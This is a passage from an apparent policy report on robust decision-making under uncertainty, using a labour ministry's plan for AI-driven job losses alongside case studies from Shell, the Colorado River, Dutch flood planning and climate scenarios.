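The labour ministry now knows which conditions would make its plan fail, and some of its officials still want to double the plan's size. A third option is to start small and expand if a signpost shows that AI is displacing workers quickly. This is an adaptive strategy, which consists of first steps, signposts to watch, and later steps that the ministry decides in advance.

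Suppose the three plans have the costs below, which include the harm to people whom the plan fails to help.

| Plan | Slow displacement | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Large | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adaptive | 2 | 5 | 10 |

No plan is cheapest in all three futures. In the slow future, the adaptive plan costs 1 more than the small one because the ministry pays for better data and for an option on extra places. In the fast future, it costs 2 more than the large one because the ministry has to expand in a hurry.

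### Rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody can agree on probabilities. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of plan $i$ in future $j$, and $n$ the number of futures. Some of the rules use regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there:

$$R_{ij} = c_{ij} - \min_k c_{kj}.$$

The lowest cost of any plan is 1 in the slow future, 5 in the medium one and 8 in the fast one. A plan's regret in each future is its cost minus the lowest cost in that future.

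| Plan | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Large | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The next table applies five rules to the ministry's plans, with each rule's winning score in bold. $N$ is the number of futures, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, represents how optimistic the decision-maker is.

| Criterion | Choose the plan with | Formula | Small | Large | Adaptive |
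|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | The lowest cost in its worst future | $\min_i \max_j c_{ij}$ | 20 | **8** | 10 |
| Savage | The lowest maximum regret | $\min_i \max_j R_{ij}$ | 12 | 7 | **2** |
| Laplace | The lowest average cost, weighting all futures equally | $\min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_{ij}$ | 9 | 8 | **5.7** |
| Hurwicz | The lowest mix of best-case and worst-case cost | $\min_i \left[\alpha \min_j c_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\max_j c_{ij}\right]$ | $20 - 19\alpha$ | 8 | $10 - 8\alpha$ |
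| Domain | The lowest cost in the most futures | $\max_i N(R_{ij} = 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Hurwicz's criterion, a pessimist with $\alpha$ below 1/4 chooses the large plan, an extreme optimist with $\alpha$ above 10/11 chooses the small one, and everyone in between chooses the adaptive plan.

The domain criterion gives a tie because each plan is cheapest in one future. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually loosen it and count the futures in which a plan comes close enough to the best. If a regret of up to 2 is acceptable, the adaptive plan passes in all three futures, the small plan in two and the large plan in one. Of the five criteria, this looser version is closest to the usual meaning of a robust strategy, one that performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures.

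### Defending the choice of rule

So the ministry can justify either the large plan or the adaptive one by picking a rule, and an official who wants a particular plan could pick the rule that favours it. The ministry should be able to explain why its rule fits its situation.

Wald's criterion compares plans only by their worst case. It favours the large plan because that plan costs 2 units less than the adaptive plan in the fast future, even though it costs 6 more in the slow future and 3 more in the medium one. It would still favour the large plan if the saving were only a hundredth of a unit. Choosing this way makes sense if a cost above 8 would be ruinous, for example because the ministry cannot borrow, but is otherwise hard to defend.

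An odder fault of Savage's criterion is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice between two others. Suppose someone proposes a plan that bets everything on fast displacement and costs 30, 30 and 1. Its regret of 29 in the slow future rules it out, but it lowers the best available cost in the fast future from 8 to 1. This raises the adaptive plan's maximum regret to 9 while the large plan's stays at 7, so the large plan is now the choice under Savage's criterion.

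Laplace's criterion depends on how analysts divide up the futures. If they split the fast future into five versions with the same costs, the adaptive plan's average rises to 8.1 and the large plan wins. The domain criterion has the same weakness.

The ministry also has to decide whether to judge plans by regret or by cost. If it only wants to keep the cost at or below 8, the large plan succeeds in all three futures and the other two plans succeed in two each. An absolute limit suits a legal duty or a fixed budget. Regret suits cases where some futures are bad whatever the ministry does, because it doesn't count unavoidable costs against a plan.

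### Bringing probabilities back in

Another way to defend a choice is to show what someone would have to believe to reject it. Suppose first that only the slow and fast futures are possible, and that the fast one has probability $p$. The small plan's expected cost is $1 + 19p$ and the adaptive plan's is $2 + 8p$, so the small plan is cheaper when

$$1 + 19p < 2 + 8p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

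The large plan is cheaper than the adaptive one only when $p$ is above 3/4. An official who gives the fast future a 15% chance and one who gives it a 60% chance should therefore both choose the adaptive plan.

If the medium future is possible too, the small plan is cheapest only when the probability of the slow future exceeds that of the medium one plus ten times that of the fast one. The large plan can be cheapest only when the probability of the fast future is above 60%. These conditions cover about 15% of the possible sets of three probabilities, and the adaptive plan is cheapest in the other 85%. The 85% is a share of possible sets of probabilities, not the chance that the adaptive plan is right, just as a count of model runs isn't a probability. Officials can find their own beliefs on the map and see how much those beliefs would have to change before a different plan became cheapest.

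All these results assume that the signal comes in time. In the fast future, a late signal would raise the adaptive plan's cost to 21 units, made up of 1 for the ministry's preparations and the small plan's cost of 20. The large plan would then become the best choice under both Savage's and Laplace's criteria.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared adaptive strategies for climate policy in one of the first studies to use what became Robust Decision Making. The standard economic view was that a carbon price is the ideal way to cut emissions. Many governments also subsidised clean technology, a popular policy with a mixed record. Robalino and Lempert examined whether, and when, these subsidies are worth adding to a carbon price.

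The answer depends on coordination failures. A new technology may get cheaper as more people adopt it, and people learn from earlier adopters whether it works, so everyone may wait for somebody else to go first. Standard economic models represented this effect poorly, and nobody knew how strong it was.

Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: no action, a carbon tax only, a subsidy only, and both. The tax and the subsidy each followed rules for changing over time.

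| Policy | How it starts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | An initial rate that rises by a fixed percentage each year | It can't rise faster than the observed social cost of carbon, and returns to its original level if the world economy falls into recession |
| Technology subsidy | Users pay a fixed percentage of the normal price | It ends for good once the technology's market share passes a success threshold, or if the share is still below a minimum after a set number of years |

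They tested the strategies in an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers. Each producer chose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers had different preferences and imperfect information, and they learned from their own experience and from one another.

The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers took a plausible range for each from the economic literature and required every run to reproduce the growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000. They also ruled out any future in which technologies spread faster than any technology on record. Then they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates, to search for the most varied set of futures that met these conditions. The search produced an ensemble of 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten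 even though they all matched the same history.

The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the subsidy alone or no action. To choose between the tax and the combination, the researchers identified the five inputs most strongly correlated with emissions. Four concerned coordination failures: how much costs fall with adoption, how fast producers learn from each other, how much they dislike risk, and what they want from a new technology. The fifth was the damage from climate change. The researchers then calculated each strategy's regret in terms of the present value of world economic output.

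The combination had lower and less variable regret than the tax alone, except where coordination failures were weak, climate damage was small, or both. In those cases it was only slightly worse, whereas the tax alone was much worse in the others. The domain criterion and Savage's criterion both favour the combination, so the choice between them didn't matter here.

Robalino and Lempert also charted which strategy has the higher expected output for different beliefs about coordination failures and climate damage. Someone with even modest expectations of either should prefer the combination. Someone who doubts subsidies can use the chart to see which beliefs would justify that doubt.

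The study's conclusions rest on varying only six of the 30 inputs. For most of the time it took to write the paper, the researchers ran another genetic search through the other inputs for a plausible future that would contradict those conclusions. They found none, which supports the conclusions but doesn't prove them. They chose the key inputs by their effect on emissions but compared the strategies on economic output, so they could have missed an input that matters only for output. They also tested only one version of each tax and subsidy, tuned to the average future, though they report that this made little difference.

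The study didn't examine whether later governments would follow the rules. By the time a subsidy fails and is supposed to end, firms and workers will depend on it.

The rule about how fast technologies spread would need care when applied to AI. Past records are a reasonable limit on how fast power stations change, but firms can switch on software overnight, so the same limit might exclude the futures in which a plan fails.

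### Setting a trigger

A trigger is the point at which a signpost sets off the next step of a plan. (Dutch water planners draw whole sequences of such steps as maps.) It works only if the time between the signal and the failure is longer than the time the ministry needs to respond:

$$\text{warning} > \text{time to publish the data} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time to act}.$$

Suppose the ministry's figures take two months to publish, the decision takes one more, and opening new places takes another six. The ministry then needs more than nine months' warning.

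The ministry took more than 3% of the workforce being in the plan as its signpost that places would run out. Its simpler model assumes that displacement is steady and people find work at a constant rate. In that model, if AI displaces 30% of jobs over five years and the average job search lasts a year, the share out of work rises from 3% to 4% in about five months. That is too little warning, because the plan would be full for four months before new places opened.

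The table compares three signals across the 27 runs from that model, with time counted from the start of the job losses. The plan fails in nine of the runs. A false alarm is a run in which the signal appears but the plan would have worked.

| Signal | Failures with enough warning (of 9) | False alarms (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3% in the plan | 2 | 1 |
| More than 2% in the plan | 3 | 6 |
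| Three months of data on job losses and job searches imply a level above 4% | 5 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to 2% catches one more failure and adds five false alarms. In the ministry's original calculation, doubling the plan costs 3 units and prevents 10 units of harm, so expanding it yields a net gain of 7 if the expansion is needed and a loss of 3 if it isn't. The lower threshold therefore isn't worth adopting unless the ministry has reason to think the extra failure is much more likely than the false alarms.

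The last signal does better because it measures how fast people are losing and finding jobs, not how many are already out of work. In practice it would give some false alarms, since real data are noisy and job losses don't come at a steady rate.

The ministry could also respond faster. If an option on college places cuts the time to open them from six months to three, the last signal gives enough warning in seven of the nine failures. In the other two, AI displaces half of all jobs in five years and people search for work for a year or more. The plan is full about six months after the losses begin, so any signal that needs three months of data on job losses comes too late.

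Real job losses may be even more concentrated in time. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession. A trigger based on unemployment could then be reached when most of the damage was already under way.

Wages might give earlier warning. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic change depends on how well AI agents coordinate with each other as well as on their individual skills. Imas concludes that people should track agents' coordination more closely and that AI's impact will probably appear in wages before employment. If so, the ministry should watch pay in the occupations most exposed to AI. However, this prediction comes from theory. Among the US graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment and earnings both fell, so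 wages might not have given earlier warning.

Some published plans tie later steps to observed unemployment. For a scenario with 10% unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance, support for particular sectors and relief for basic needs. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, it proposes moving to lasting income replacement, with new tax revenue and perhaps a basic income or shared ownership of capital. Anthropic says it is less certain about this last stage. Because new taxes are among the slowest things a government can arrange, this stage probably needs the earliest trigger, even though it is the most drastic.

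### RAND's triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set clear triggers for reassessing their AI plans. In their two examples, planners would revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By December 2026 events had come close to both triggers, but neither is precise enough to say for certain whether it has been met.

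For software projects, the answer depends on how often the AI must succeed. METR estimated that a leading model in December 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take four more doublings, which would happen by about February 2027 at double the 2019–2025 rate. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the starting point is 3.1 hours in the spring of 2026, and the same rate gives a date around September 2027. These are rough extrapolations, and progress may have been faster. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and somebody who counts a single success as a demonstration might say that AI has already passed the test.

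There is no standard measure of how much AI research AI has automated. One crude approach is to infer it from speed. If AI does a share $s$ of the research in no time and the rest takes as long as before, research goes

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as fast. Automating half of it would double the speed. The speed-up of at least 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic corresponds to a share of 41%. The true share could be higher, since AI does take some time to do its part.

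Other evidence suggests that people still do much of the most inventive work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast dates forward in November without waiting for either trigger. They did so because of METR's evidence about speed, which is easier to estimate than the share of research that AI has automated. A government that waited for a clear answer on RAND's examples would still be planning on the old assumption.

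Sarma and colleagues also list indicators to follow and give their status in early 2026, but some entries are already out of date. They rate leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, the test's publisher. They also say models have limited ability to carry out complex security operations alone. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, so an agency that took that result as its signal had less than eight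 months to prepare.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people disagree at the time about what they mean, and that the right response depends on circumstances.

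Governments had mostly not promised to do anything when AI passed an exam, so their inaction is only weak evidence that such promises fail. A trigger can also start a review without dictating its result. The ministry could expand automatically where a needless expansion would cost little to reverse. For costlier steps, it could require the minister to decide within a month and publish the reasons.

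The right kind of evidence also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has been shown to be capable of, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They would base help for workers on observed effects such as job losses and changes in wages, but they add that the government has to set up the programs beforehand. Money for better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and administer.

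People who have rehearsed such a crisis doubt there would be time to respond. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) report on 26 RAND tabletop games and warn that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the US government now has. The games are evidence of what the players believed, not of how fast workers would be displaced. But if the players are right, observed job losses would come too late to trigger any response that takes a long time to put in place.

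### Expectation or observation

The alternative is to act on what people expect. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

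Five days earlier, METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated from the record that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Anthropic based its own declaration on a forecast. The two don't necessarily conflict, since a company can improve faster without being sure how much of the speedup its current models caused. But if the policy had relied only on observation, Anthropic could have spent months arguing about causes before it had to act.

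An expectation gives more warning than a measurement, so it is useful when protective measures are slow to build. It is also easier to manipulate, because outsiders can't inspect it in the same way and a company that wants to avoid a burdensome duty can lower its expectations slightly. Even METR's measurement relied on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

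A trigger based on expectation applies the break-even test for a hedge to the probability that the event will happen within the time the action takes. A company or ministry could make the trigger checkable by stating the probability, the date and the forecasters in advance. For example, the labour ministry might expand its plan when the median forecast from three named outside panels is at least a 30% chance that more than 4% of the workforce will be out of work within a year.

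It could use both kinds of trigger, depending on the cost of each step. Drafting the law and buying options on places are slow and fairly cheap, so it could start them when it expects job losses. It could wait until it observes job losses before hiring teachers and paying for courses. This plan still fails in the two fastest runs unless the preparations cut the final step to a few weeks, so an official who takes those runs seriously has a reason to open some places now.

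### Comparing economic policies for AGI

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) say in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that policies robust to different AI scenarios would be especially valuable. Several groups have tried to identify such policies. In October 2025 Anthropic sorted nine categories of policy ideas by the scenarios they were meant for, and some were meant for nearly all scenarios.

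*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, July 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, evaluates eleven economic policies for managing disruption from AI. Its standards are durability across scenarios, people's agency and democratic power, their welfare and resilience, and feasibility. The separate standards matter because a policy could be durable and still be impossible to pass.

Robustness differs slightly from durability because it also depends on what the alternatives would have achieved in the same future. The ministry's large plan costs 8 units in every future, so it is as durable as a plan can be, but in the slow future it costs 7 units more than the small plan.

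A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, comes closer to this comparison. It uses an automated multi-agent evaluation to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in conditions ranging from a mild shock to a theoretical economy without human labour. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

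A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a set level, and pays less as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees 10,000 a year and withdraws half of whatever a person earns. Someone earning 12,000 gets 4,000, and would get the full 10,000 after losing that job. Because the payment depends on each person's income, the policy adapts to a wave of job losses without a trigger, and the government doesn't have to detect the wave before it can help. The cost also rises automatically, so the policy still depends on a source of revenue that would hold up through the same job losses.

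A computed test would run each policy through the same large set of futures, calculate its regret and search for the conditions in which it fails. It could start from the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which converts paths of AI progress into output, wages and unemployment between 2026 and 2030. The paper illustrates the model with three scenarios. The mildest adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, while the most severe leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. An exploratory version would vary the model's inputs across the range these scenarios cover and beyond it.

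Calculating total wages can correct the plausible judgement that a fall in labour's share of income rules out a payroll tax as a source of money. In the most extreme of the three scenarios, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, but economic growth reaches 15% a year. Total wages fall only if the economy has grown by less than a third since the start. Whether the tax raises less money therefore depends on timing as well as on labour's share, and a single rating for durability would not show this.

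Computation would also help compare combinations of policies. If a government can adopt or omit each of eleven policies, there are 2,048 possible packages. Testing each package in 1,000 futures would take about two million runs, which is feasible for a small model. The results could show, for example, that wage subsidies and retraining are each weak alone but work well together, or that two durable policies rely on revenue from the same shrinking tax.

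The model would first have to represent each policy, but *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* mainly represents the economy that the policies would act on. It also stops at 2030, before some of the slower policies would take full effect. Running the model could not show how much democratic power is worth compared with income, so the judgements that Jacobs and Imas make on their other standards would still be necessary.

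## What use in other fields has shown

Planners in energy, water and climate research have used these methods, or close relatives of them, for up to fifty years. The best-known cases are Shell's scenarios before the 1973 oil shock, a study of the Colorado River, the Dutch programme for flood protection and fresh water, and the scenarios that climate researchers share. Only the Colorado study followed Robust Decision Making closely, while the others used parts of it, such as inventing contrasting futures or deciding later steps in advance.

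### Shell and the oil shock

In the late 1960s the oil company Royal Dutch Shell had to decide how many tankers and refineries to build for a market that had always grown. Its computerised planning system covered the next six years, and the managers who used it assumed that past trends would continue.

Shell first tried scenarios on the French market. Its planners crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's rules for the oil trade, to get four stories. Wack (1985), who led the work for a decade, gives the best-known account of it in *Scenarios*. He thought the four stories only restated obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, add that such grids were never central to Shell's practice, though people often credit them to the company.

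Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income from pumping much more of it. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink within about five years, and after that it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. The team came to see a squeeze on supply as nearly certain, but was unsure when it would come, how far prices would rise and how governments would react.

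In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. In the B family, enough oil kept flowing. The B scenarios showed managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as before, which is much the same as listing a plan's load-bearing assumptions. One B scenario required three "miracles", the first being very large discoveries in every oil province at once. Shell's explorers put the chance at 30% for each province. With four provinces and independent finds, the chance of all four would be $0.3^4$, or less than 1%.

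Managers were impressed, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the scenarios. For 1973 the team therefore made the disruption its standard expectation. It also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. That October, Arab producers imposed an embargo. Wack credits the scenarios with giving managers across a decentralised company a common picture of the new situation, so each national business could respond in its own way.

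Other insiders remember it less favourably. Jefferson, Shell's chief economist from January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that a January 1971 study treated oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15, and a year later the official price of Saudi light crude was $11.65. Shell's planners had the direction right, but a manager who tested a refinery against their highest price would have used about half the price that followed. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10–12, though he was writing fifty years afterwards.

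Even the dates are in dispute. Wack places Shell's "Rapids" scenarios in 1973, before the embargo, while Jefferson says the term first appeared in a planning book of October 1974. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a historian's study of the company's scenario archive, dates the start of work on the Rapids to 1971. The people involved disagree about what Shell's planners wrote before the shock, so the story is poor evidence of foresight.

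The account of Shell's scenarios also leaves out how well other companies anticipated events. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell's rival BP had foreseen in a study that the oil producers' actions would constrain supply. Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They think the global scenarios helped decisions only indirectly, by getting managers to question and discuss their assumptions.

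The scenarios did change at least one large decision, and Shell lost money on it. Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, partly because of a 1971 scenario with high demand for coal and nuclear power. By 1981 it had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and it sold its share. A scenario can make an investment look sensible when nobody has tested it against the other scenarios, a step that robust methods add.

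Shell later had a better experience, in one respect, with a computer model of the world energy market that its planners built in 2007. Within a few years, the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident had all happened, and none of them fit the model. But the planners had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession, so when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, they were able to present recession scenarios to Shell's executives within days.

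### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven US states and part of Mexico. Agreements going back to 1922 entitle its users to 16.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep). The river's natural flow over the last century averaged about 15 million acre-feet a year. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams, and the seven states completed a study of how to keep supply and demand in balance until 2060.

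Nobody could agree on how much water the river would carry, so the analysts used four kinds of evidence. They took 103 sequences of flows from the measured record, 1,244 from tree rings, 500 from a blend of the two and 112 from climate models. They ran each sequence with six levels of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs:

$$(103 + 1{,}244 + 500 + 112) \times 6 \times 2 = 23{,}508 \text{ futures}.$$

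RAND's analysts then used scenario discovery to find the conditions in which the system fails.

| Failure | Average flow over the whole period | Average flow in the driest eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, falls below 1,000 feet above sea level | Below 15 million acre-feet a year | Below 13 million |
| The upstream states cannot deliver the water they owe downstream | Below 13.8 million | Below 11.2 million |

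A river flow slightly below the historical average and one long drought were enough to put Lake Mead at risk, which is an alarmingly mild set of conditions. From 2000 to 2018 the river's flow averaged about 12.4 million acre-feet a year, so the system was already at risk while the study was under way.

*New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities, saving water on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective. Other actions, such as desalinating seawater or storing water underground, might be worth their cost in futures that required more investment. People who disagree about the climate can therefore start with the consistently effective actions and argue about the rest later.

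The study did not commit anyone to the list, however. Groves and colleagues describe it as a foundation for discussions about a strategy. The states agreed on a drought plan in 2019. The federal government declared the first official shortage in 2021, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls the severity and length of the drought unexpected, even though the ensemble included many futures that were just as dry. The analysts had identified the problem nearly a decade before the shortage, but using less water required particular farms and cities to give some up, and the analysts could not settle which ones by modelling.

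The Bureau began exploring the methods for this study and was still developing them ten years later to help design new operating rules. This suggests that its staff found them useful, but it does not show that the river is better managed than it would have been without them.

### Adaptive pathways in the Netherlands

A large part of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and its government has to decide on dikes and barriers that will stand for a century. In 2008 an official committee proposed preparing for a much higher sea, partly by raising the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, by up to 1.5 metres. The lake could then keep draining into the sea by gravity and hold more fresh water for dry summers. But raising it would also have meant rebuilding dikes and harbours all around the shore for a rise in sea level that might come late or not at all.

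The Delta Programme, which took over the planning, asked how much change the existing system could stand. Its planners call this limit an adaptation tipping point, the amount of change at which a measure no longer meets its objective. For example, engineers designed the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, to allow for about 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. Because the limit is stated in centimetres, planners need a forecast only to estimate when the sea will reach it.

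| Rate of sea-level rise | Years until the 50 cm allowance runs out |
|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 100 |
| 10 mm a year | 50 |
| 20 mm a year | 25 |

If planning and building a replacement takes 25 years, the government can wait in the first two cases but would have to start at once in the third.

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues turned such limits into maps that look like those of an underground railway. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations mark where planners can change to another measure. The map shows which lines planners can still reach after a given first step. A cheap measure that leads only to dead ends may be a worse start than a more expensive one that keeps several lines open.

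In 2014 the government decided to keep the IJsselmeer's average winter level unchanged until at least 2050 and to pump water out to sea when it cannot drain by gravity. It also decided to let the summer level vary, which stores an extra 20 centimetres of water, or some 400 million cubic metres over about 2,000 square kilometres of lakes. The method thus changed the government's decision from a huge early investment to a small step that still allows the lake to be raised further after 2050.

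It is too early to say whether the choice was right, because sea level has not yet reached the tipping points. The programme's main achievement so far is administrative. It has its own commissioner, a fund of roughly €1 billion a year and a full review of its main decisions every six years, so somebody is responsible for noticing when a limit is near.

The signposts have proved harder to use. Sea level varies so much from year to year that an acceleration can take decades to show up in tide gauges. In 2018 Dutch researchers warned that melting in Antarctica could make the sea rise much faster after 2050, and in 2019 the government started a research programme on the consequences. It acted on the warning because waiting for the gauges to confirm it could have left too little time to build defences.

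### The shared climate scenarios

Thousands of teams do climate research, and their results are comparable only if they start from the same assumptions, so researchers agreed on a common set of scenarios. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) describes the usual way of making such scenarios, called story-and-simulation. Experts and interested parties write a few storylines about the future, and modellers turn these into numbers. The two groups then revise the stories and the numbers until they are consistent.

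Climate researchers began using four greenhouse gas pathways around 2011. Each is named for the extra heating it would cause in 2100, in watts per square metre: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5. A later set of five storylines covers population, economic growth and politics. The developers did not assign probabilities to any of the pathways or storylines.

The highest pathway, RCP8.5, was a high-end case even among futures without climate policy. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the future to expect if governments did nothing new. Hausfather and Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. They estimated warming by 2100 at around 3°C under existing policies, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

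Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year. They found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, more closely than any other pathway did. This is limited support, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020 and the objection to RCP8.5 was mainly about coal use late in the century.

Both sides can accept some uses of the high case. A researcher who wants to know how a forest responds to great heat needs a hot scenario, and an engineer may want to know whether a dam would survive one. But using the high case as the baseline for judging a policy makes the policy look more beneficial than it is. In the labour ministry's most extreme model run, 20% of the workforce is out of work. If officials called that run "business as usual", almost any programme would seem to prevent a lot of harm, although most of that harm would not have happened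 even without the programme.

The scenarios' makers gave no probabilities, so readers inferred how likely a scenario was from its label. A group that publishes scenarios without probabilities should at least say which uses each one suits, and should avoid labels that sound like forecasts.

### Do the methods improve decisions?

When Dewar and colleagues set out assumption-based planning for the Army, they wrote that "nothing done in the short term" can prove that a planning method works. Following a single plan for years can't prove it either, unless somebody runs a competing plan alongside it. They proposed to ask instead whether planners find the method useful, and by that standard they called it a success. This is a low standard, since people can enjoy a workshop that makes no difference to what they do.

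Nobody has run a real trial, which isn't surprising, because it would have to be very large. Suppose a good method raises the share of plans that succeed from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 organisations using the method and 390 not using it. They would then have to wait until all the plans had succeeded or failed.

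The evidence that scenario planning works is mostly testimony. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most of the literature asserts that it works but rarely backs this up in a robust or standard way. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) rates the research as high in practical relevance but low in rigour, and warns that practitioners' accounts are often biased. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies in which formal foresight efforts added value, for example by helping firms to perceive change, but companies that pay for such efforts have reasons to think well of them.

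Laboratory experiments can use control groups, though they replace real decisions with exercises. One of the oldest findings is that added detail can make a scenario easier to believe, which is a risk for scenario writers because they all add detail. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Their average answer was 0.47%, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

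Considering several stories may work against this. Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is a benefit if their ranges were already too narrow. In 2015, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues asked experts in the field to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' confidence did not change on the whole, but they came to prefer more flexible investments. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe the evidence that scenario planning counters bias as mixed, which seems fair.

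An experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), *Testing the scenario hypothesis*, comes closest to testing Robust Decision Making. Participants recommended how to manage a fishery under great uncertainty. All of them used a computer tool to explore many options, but it showed some of them the uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others as a forecast. The two groups explored in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

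So the way analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose. The change is an improvement only if robust strategies are the right ones, an assumption built into the experiment. If people just become more cautious when they look at bad futures, scenarios may lead them to judge plans only by their worst case. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method aims for better decisions, not better predictions. That aim is reasonable, but it rules out the easiest way to check the method, which is to score its predictions.

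Modellers can check whether an ensemble is wide enough. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that generates chains of events from a set of rules, and started it from the state of the world on 1 January 2021. Among six countries, there are 15 pairs that could go to war. In the program's scenarios, five of these pairs did, including all three that were actually at war by 2026. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. But the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had started, so hindsight may have helped them. The test would be much stronger if modellers published their ensembles in advance.

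Studies inside organisations suggest that the method often fails before anyone can measure its effect. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or what they assumed, and only some could point to a changed investment or business model. Companies could also choose scenarios that made them look good.

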